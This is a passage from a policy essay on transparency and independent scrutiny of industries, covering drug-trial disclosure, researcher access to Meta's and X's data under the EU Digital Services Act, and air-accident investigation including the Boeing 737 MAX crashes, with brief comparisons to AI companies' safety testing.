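In November 2010 the European Medicines Agency announced that it intended to publish companies' full reports once it had decided whether to approve a drug. The main objections were that the reports might identify patients, reveal commercial secrets or let critics select data unfairly. Doshi and colleagues replied that the agency could black out personal details, and that researchers could register their plans in advance, as companies do. They found no commercially sensitive information in the Tamiflu reports, which the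 agency had released with few redactions.

A European plan to publish the reports that companies submit would not have solved the whole Tamiflu problem, because the agency itself lacked some of the reports. Rules for new trials also do little for older medicines. In 2014, the Public Accounts Committee complained that none of the latest proposals properly covered past trials of drugs that doctors were still prescribing.

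Even public bodies in the same country may not share the data they hold. In 2013 Britain's medicines regulator did not routinely pass companies' data to NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth paying for, although both answered to the health department. NICE had no legal power to demand the data from companies and relied on a declaration from each company's British medical director, who might not know about trials in other countries.

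### Compliance and enforcement

Companies and universities have not always obeyed the American law on posting trial results. By 2021 those that had missed the deadline could have owed more than $5 billion in fines, which the government had not collected. Turner and colleagues blamed a lack of political will. Many journals that officially required advance registration still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

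The rules probably still helped. Studies of heart and diabetes drugs found less selective publication of trials for drugs approved after the 2007 law than for drugs approved before it. In the 2022 follow-up, every trial of the two newest antidepressants, both approved in 2013, had an accurate published article. But lawsuits and bad publicity had also made companies more careful, so the improvement was not due to the law alone.

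Turner and colleagues also want journals to accept or reject a study before anyone knows its result. More than 300 journals offered this option in 2021, though few major medical journals did. Journals that did this couldn't reject a trial because its result was disappointing, but a company could still avoid them.

### Why trials are easier to regulate than other research

These rules are possible because a clinical trial is a distinct event, with a start date, a known group of participants and a primary outcome that its organisers can state beforehand. People can therefore agree on whether a company has registered a trial and posted the result. A rule requiring a company to disclose everything it knows about its product's dangers would be much harder to enforce.

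The FDA's power to keep a drug off the market matters even more. A company cannot avoid scrutiny by running no trials, because then it could not sell the drug. It must also tell the FDA which trials it is relying on before it knows their results. Turner's group could calculate that 31% of the trials were unpublished only because the FDA had a list of all 74.

AI companies have no comparable duty to list their safety tests in advance. A company could test a model in ten ways and describe only the four most reassuring results in its system card, and outsiders would not know that the other six tests existed. A registry of planned tests could help, but AI developers run many informal tests and change their models as they go, so regulators would first have to decide which tests must be registered.

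Drug rules also have limits that a registry of AI tests would share. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and the FDA was concerned that it might cause heart attacks. A proposed trial to test this never took place. The danger became clear in a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, and the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004.

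## Social media companies and outside researchers

Unlike a drug company, a social media company can change what a billion people see without outside approval, and no regulator keeps a list of the experiments it runs on its users. Outside researchers can read public posts, but they depend on the company to tell them who saw those posts and why.

### The leaked studies of teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released tens of thousands of pages of internal documents with the help of Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal. That October she told Congress that Facebook's products harmed children and that its leaders knew how to make the products safer but would not. The company, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta the same month.

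The studies that attracted the most attention asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel. The Journal reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had concerns about their bodies. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems it asked about, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

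These answers are weak evidence of harm, because people often don't know why they feel as they do. A girl who is already unhappy may spend more time on Instagram. But the same objection applies to the answers that Facebook quoted in its defence.

Teenagers can report some other experiences more reliably. Arturo Béjar, who did research at Meta, found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, according to After Babel's *Thank You, Frances Haugen* (2026). Outsiders could ask teenagers the same question, but Meta can reach a representative sample of its users much more easily. After Babel is the site of Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The site links to an archive of 35 internal Meta studies on harm to children that whistleblowers and lawsuits have made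 public.

### Internal research in court

In November 2025, unredacted court filings described a 2020 Meta experiment called Project Mercury. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports that Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

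American school districts suing Meta and other companies allege that Meta then stopped the research and published nothing. They say staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. One employee allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

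Meta denies hiding evidence of harm and says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Company spokesman Andy Stone said the experiment was a pilot and showed only that people who already thought Facebook was harming them felt better without it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026).

Stone's objection is reasonable. Researchers can't give people a placebo version of Facebook, so participants who expect to feel better without it may feel better for that reason alone. But a larger study could have asked participants what they expected and compared the results. Meta also took part in a deactivation experiment on the 2020 election, which academics published in 2024, so it evidently thought the method could answer some questions. Project Mercury could show little about how years on Instagram affect a 13-year-old, even if its result were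 valid, because it covered one week without Facebook.

A trial in Los Angeles revealed another unpublished study, Project MYST, which Meta conducted with the University of Chicago. Clubic's *Meta le sait* reports that the study surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Family rules, supervision and time limits had very little association with how much attention teenagers paid to their own use of social media. Parental controls may still help, since parents may set the strictest limits for teenagers who are already struggling. But parents relying on Meta's controls would have wanted to know about the finding.

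Companies can also refuse to do internal research, which leaves them with fewer damaging results to hide. Documents unredacted in October 2026 indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta in court of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Meta agreed to settle eight days after the trial began. If the court approves, it will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). It will also limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. Meta still denies the allegations, and because of the settlement,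 this trial will not decide who was right about the research.

The settlement requires an independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information and the right to communicate with the states' attorneys general. The auditor could help officials check whether Meta keeps its promises, but outside researchers would still need data to find out whether the new limits help teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026) points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that these data have become harder to get.

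### Research with Meta's permission

Before the leak, Facebook had given outside researchers a large dataset of links that people had shared on its platform, through an academic partnership called Social Science One. In 2021 the company admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear. Researchers who had treated the dataset as complete had to reconsider their results, and they could not have fixed the problem themselves because only Facebook had the missing records.

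Meta gave academics much closer access for a set of studies on the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta staff on experiments that nobody outside the company could have run. They planned 16 papers and published the first four in July 2023, Reason reported. Michael Wagner, an academic the project had asked to observe its work, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

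One of those four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, tested how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. The researchers randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as growing political polarisation.

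#### The emergency changes

During the study, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed, partly to stop false claims of election fraud from spreading. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess's paper did not report these changes, and that because of them it had compared the newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

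Bagchi and colleagues used the dataset of shared links and found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between the election on November 3 and early March than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found that the ordinary feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, and the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of this difference.

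A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in the newest-first feed came from untrustworthy sources, and 59 in the ordinary feed. If the changes reduced the ordinary feed's number by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them. If they took effect on election day, they covered 51 of the study's 91 days, and the number would have been about 68. In either case, the ordinary feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but by 22% or 32% instead of 41%.

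This calculation is only a guide, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to unreliable news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. Bagchi's group acknowledged that the amount of election misinformation may have changed over the same period. If it rose, the 24% may understate the effect of the emergency changes.

*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside a letter from the original authors and an editorial. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". That was a fair general warning, but readers could not learn from it that the system changed during the experiment. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers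 had not discussed this widely. The information was therefore public, and the academics could have done more to explain it.

Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. The public still does not know the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and reverse the changes afterwards. They do not show that Meta did this, and Meta had an obvious reason to make changes during a disputed election.

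Bagchi's group used data from Meta to criticise a study that Meta had helped to produce. Meta took no part in the group's research and did not review it. Even incomplete data can therefore help outside researchers check a company's claims, as long as they can publish without the company's approval.

The election project was still producing results in July 2026, when a new paper found that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and that removing these from their feeds did not measurably change what they believed. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a researcher at the university called the paper the most rigorous study of the question so far but warned that platforms might use it to excuse themselves. A result about most users can also miss harm to the few who see a great deal of false information.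 The public had waited almost six years for this evidence about the 2020 election, and the platforms had changed considerably in that time.

### The loss of research tools

Researchers who don't work with a social media company need another way to collect posts in large numbers. Twitter let academics do this for free through an API until 2023, the year it became X. Comparable access now costs at least $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

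In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Bagchi and colleagues noted that Facebook had not updated its dataset of shared links since 2022, so researchers could not use it to repeat the group's analysis for the 2024 election.

The number of published papers is a poor measure of the damage done when a company cuts off access to its data. Researchers may keep publishing from old data for years, or switch to a platform that is easier to study. A graduate student who cannot afford $60,000 may never start the project. In September 2026, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers to studying subjects such as children's wellbeing and misinformation (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

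### Europe's right of access

The EU's Digital Services Act replaces some of this voluntary access with a legal right. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", including threats to elections, public health and children's wellbeing.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
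|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, likes and shares | What individual users saw, or the results of tests on an algorithm |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at academic institutions, after vetting |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company is based |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Requests granted | Varies widely by company | None by mid-September 2026 |

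Applicants for either kind of data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for what their research needs. They don't have to be based in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists further conditions for internal data. For example, the data must not be otherwise publicly available, and researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

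A researcher can apply for internal data through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company is based makes the decision. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because many of the largest companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request for the data.

The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can do this if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would cause significant risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The regulator makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves what to remove from their evaluators' reports.

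So far this right has produced very little. Regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, almost 11 months after the process opened. A slow start is understandable, because the first applicants and regulators have to work out what a good application looks like. But some of these companies change their products every week, so the data may be out of date by the time researchers receive it.

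Researchers also have to describe data that they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that companies may reject requests as too broad when applicants don't know enough to narrow them. To address this, the law requires companies to publish catalogues of their internal data. Bruns, reporting a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

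#### The case against X

Companies have treated requests for public data very differently. According to Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The European Commission put X's approval rate at just under 5%. These figures may cover different periods or reflect different ways of counting unfinished applications. But both companies are large and subject to the same law, so size alone cannot explain the gap between their approval rates.

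In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers. The Commission's reasoning became public in January, when Republicans on a US House committee published the decision and called it evidence of censorship. But the part about researchers concerned data that anyone could already see on X or buy through its API.

X had turned down researchers who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*, the Commission ruled that this requirement was too strict and that taking more than two months to answer was an unlawful delay. Eligible researchers may scrape public posts (collect them automatically) without X's permission, and X cannot forbid this in its terms of service.

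In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised to allow scraping by eligible researchers, process applications faster and give free access to its API. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) worries that X may have made the promises only to avoid further penalties, and argues that researchers will have to test them by applying.

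The Commission has opened proceedings against several other companies and accepted binding promises from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site. In December 2026 it began a wider evaluation of the act and hopes to finish it by November 2027.

#### Checking the data

Even approved researchers may get incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that companies can decide which types of post, account and historical record to include, and that the results differ from what ordinary users see. Researchers can check some public data by scraping the same pages, but they usually have no second copy of internal records to check against. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, Victor Alamercery of the European Commission suggested comparing internal records with court documents, advertising records and companies' published reports, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*.

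The law will soon apply to ChatGPT as well, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 because it can search the web for its users. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers could then use Article 40 to request some of the usage records that the EU's AI Act leaves with the company. It is unclear how much regulators will approve, since conversations with a chatbot are far more private than posts on X.

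### Researchers' ties to the companies

Readers also need to know which researchers have ties to the companies they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties recent enough for the journal to require disclosure, which meant within three to five years.

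By this definition, 49% of the papers had at least one author with a tie, but only 20% had a tie that a reader could have found from the paper itself. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie that the researchers could find, and many papers have several authors. If each author independently had a one-in-five chance of a tie, about half of papers with three authors would include one. A tie can also be as slight as having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee. The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse, because the journals' rules required authors to report such ties.

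The ties are also concentrated among a few scientists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author received funding from a company or collaborated with one, and found that 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Companies may prefer to work with friendly researchers, but they may also seek out the most successful ones, and access to company data may help researchers succeed.

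These scientists also help decide what others can publish. About a third of the academic editors had ties to industry, and none of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. Among 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this rate to estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie to industry through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is less certain than the others, because most reviewers are anonymous and those who give their names may not be typical.

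But the search probably missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also looked for signs that the ties affected what researchers study. Authors with ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines, and less common in research on how platforms and networks shape what spreads. One would expect this pattern if companies encouraged scientists to study users' mistakes instead of the companies' own designs. But the study, a preprint, compared topics rather than conclusions, and it cannot show whether company money drew researchers to these topics or went to people already interested in them.

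Meta employees discussed how to influence academics. Meeting notes from March 2023, unredacted in October 2026, include the aim to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt. According to Cailin O'Connor, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, Meta had argued that such documents should stay confidential because its lawyers were involved, but the judge disagreed. UA.News' *Meta discussed turning academics against Haidt* reports The Verge's caution that the notes may record early ideas and that nobody knows whether Meta acted on them.

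Many academics disagree with Haidt for their own reasons. One Meta executive hoped to get "Gellman", probably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a critical article. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* that Gelman said nobody at Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's claims, complained that a newspaper article about the notes had implied that Meta paid her to do so. She said Meta had never approached her to shape what she said, and that her views came from years of her own research on teenagers.

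## Aviation, a concentrated industry with public accident reports

The public can learn about the risks of a concentrated industry, as it does in aviation. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and an airline that distrusts both has almost no other supplier. Yet the causes of most airliner crashes become public, and flying has become safer partly because the industry learns from them. According to the airline trade body IATA (2026), there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

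Aviation does not achieve this by publishing everything. Most of the arrangements that produce this knowledge also keep something confidential.

### Independent investigators

The basic rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty administered by ICAO, a United Nations agency. They date from 1951 and bind member states unless a state formally notifies ICAO that its practice differs, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. According to IATA's summary of the rules, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the investigators must be independent of the country's aviation authorities. The country that built the aircraft can send its own experts, so American investigators take part when a Boeing crashes abroad.

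In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, so a manufacturer cannot decide which records investigators see. By contrast, the researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face had to work with what OpenAI gave them.

Annex 13 investigations aim only to prevent accidents and do not assign blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The U.S. Code reinforces this by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a judge threw out such a report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it.

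This gives a company's engineers one less reason to be guarded with investigators. Victims' families can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. The company therefore gets much less protection than it would from a safe harbour against lawsuits over the harm itself.

### Published reports

The investigating country has 30 days to send ICAO a preliminary report, which it may keep confidential. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the country must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can.

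Many countries do not complete accident reports as the convention requires. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports due for accidents between 2019 and 2023. There were 203 accidents in that period, according to *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, so about 75 reports were missing or incomplete. The completion rate was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa. In an earlier count covering 2018 to 2023, IATA found no final report for 12 accidents that had killed 242 people in total.

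Governments are responsible for these reports, so the gaps are weak evidence about Boeing or Airbus. IATA suspects that many countries have lost the ability to investigate accidents because they have so few of them. Some governments also have political reasons to avoid an investigation, for example if their own forces may have shot down the aircraft.

In March 2026 ICAO changed Annex 13 because countries had ended some investigations early or handed them to other organisations, which delayed or prevented final reports. From November 2028, the rules will state clearly that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest either invite outside observers or let another country investigate.

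### Flight recorders

Large airliners must carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the movement of the controls, and the other stores cockpit sound, so investigators can reconstruct a flight even if everyone on board has died. A manufacturer cannot simply blame the pilots if the recorded measurements show that the aircraft moved its own controls.

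Final reports usually include the important measurements. The NTSB publishes relevant parts of the cockpit transcript but not the recording. The U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* bars people involved in a lawsuit, with some exceptions, from obtaining the unpublished parts through the courts. If anyone could listen to the recordings later, pilots would have more reason to resist cockpit microphones or to watch what they said.

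### Confidential reports to NASA

Crews see many dangerous mistakes that never lead to an accident. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington when its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, as NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts.

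In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme to collect such reports. After six months it had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason not to confess to it. The main pilots' union wanted NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The FAA agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

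The FAA gives limited immunity from penalties to people who file reports, but not for crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or accidents. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes reports in a searchable public database. It also alerts the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards. NASA says it has never revealed who sent a report.

NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The public can learn far more about mistakes in aviation because NASA doesn't reveal who made them.

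The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample. If reports of a problem double, the problem may have become more common, or crews may just have started paying attention to it.

### Pooled airline data

Many airlines have their own confidential reporting programmes, set up with the FAA and their pilots' unions. These can collect details that employees might not send to a national system. But NASA points out that airlines may be tempted to suppress reports that make them look bad or put them at a disadvantage. If an airline keeps its reports to itself, other airlines also cannot learn from them, as happened to TWA in 1974. Most of these programmes therefore share their reports with NASA. By September 2010, NASA had secure electronic connections to 142 programmes at 57 airlines.

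Airlines also pool information about incidents and ordinary flights. The FAA's main programme for this combines measurements from aircraft with reports from crews, after removing identifying details. IATA runs an international exchange for incident data, in which reports of jammed satellite navigation signals rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false GPS signals rose by 193%.

The public sees totals like these but not which airline reported what. If the names were public, an airline that reported its problems honestly could look more dangerous than one that hid them.

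### The two 737 MAX crashes

These arrangements mostly collect evidence from aircraft that are already flying. Before a new model enters service, its manufacturer has most of the evidence about whether the design is safe.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had been carrying passengers for less than two years.

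In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull it up.

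The same aircraft had almost crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out this remedy, so the next crew did not know about it.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew

The fullest public account of the period before the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers might suspect that its harsher judgements are partisan, but many of the emails and test results it relies on are public.

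| Finding | Boeing knew | The FAA knew | Outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | November 2012 | No evidence that Boeing told it before the crashes | October 2019 |
| MCAS existed | By 2012 | Before it approved the MAX | November 2018 |
| A sensor warning did not work on most MAXs | August 2017 | After the first crash | After the first crash |
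| Without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes | Unclear | December 2018 | December 2019 |

When MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, the test pilot described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the simulator finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

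Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. In 2013 its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". If the FAA had required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or at least $200 million on the airline's 200 firm orders.

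In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Some people at the top of the project also lacked important information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the simulator test. A rule requiring Boeing's leaders to disclose everything they personally knew would not have revealed any of these three facts.

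The sensor warning should have told pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. It continued delivering the aircraft and gave Lion Air a manual that described the warning as if it worked.

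### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. The practical argument for this is that those engineers know the aircraft well and the FAA would otherwise need many more of its own. But Boeing employed the engineers who did this for its aircraft, and could affect their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

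At least four of these employees knew about the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016, one raised concerns about faulty readings and about whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed those concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

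The FAA also made serious mistakes. Its offices did not share enough information about MCAS, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months later.

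After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also removed a reference to MCAS from a draft of its emergency instructions, so by then the regulator was partly to blame for what the public didn't know.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the approval of the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

It is hard to say how much concentration contributed to the failure. The committee blames the rush partly on competition with Airbus, which was selling a new version of its A320. More competitors might have put Boeing under even more pressure. But Boeing was the only American company building large airliners, which may have made the FAA more reluctant to challenge it.

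### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new design, including any systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and a manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with them.

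An expert panel required by the act published its review in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the group of employees who act for the FAA and reduced the opportunities to interfere with them, but that managers could still retaliate against these employees, for instance through their pay. The panel also found a disconnect over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff.

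By then another MAX had been in a serious accident. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an almost new aircraft during an Alaska Airlines flight. Everyone survived. The NTSB reported a month later that four bolts had been missing. In 2025 it blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing and found that the FAA's oversight had been ineffective. The reform had not solved the problems at either organisation, but the public learned the immediate cause within weeks.

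### What made the system work

A manufacturer cannot conceal that an airliner has crashed. Investigators know which aircraft it was, who built and repaired it, and which others share its design, so two similar crashes soon make people suspect the model. The FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the United States three days after the Ethiopian crash, after China, the EU and Canada had acted. Investigators also have the legal power to find out what went wrong.

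Airlines have a commercial reason to cooperate as well. A crash can frighten passengers away from flying, and a fault in a Boeing model threatens every airline that owns it. IATA, which represents more than 370 airlines, complains about missing accident reports because its members want to learn from them. Manufacturers have a similar long-term interest in safety, but Boeing's contract with Southwest gave it an immediate reason to avoid extra training.

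This system took decades to build and is expensive to run. The NTSB, which also investigates accidents on railways, roads and water, had a budget of about $140 million in 2024. NASA received more than 400 reports per working day in 2023, and someone has to process each one. The FAA gave up the power to punish some honest mistakes, and victims' families cannot use the NTSB's conclusions in court.

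Disasters also prompted some of the most important improvements. The United States created its confidential reporting system after 92 people died on TWA Flight 514, and made manufacturers disclose more about their flight-control software after 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes.
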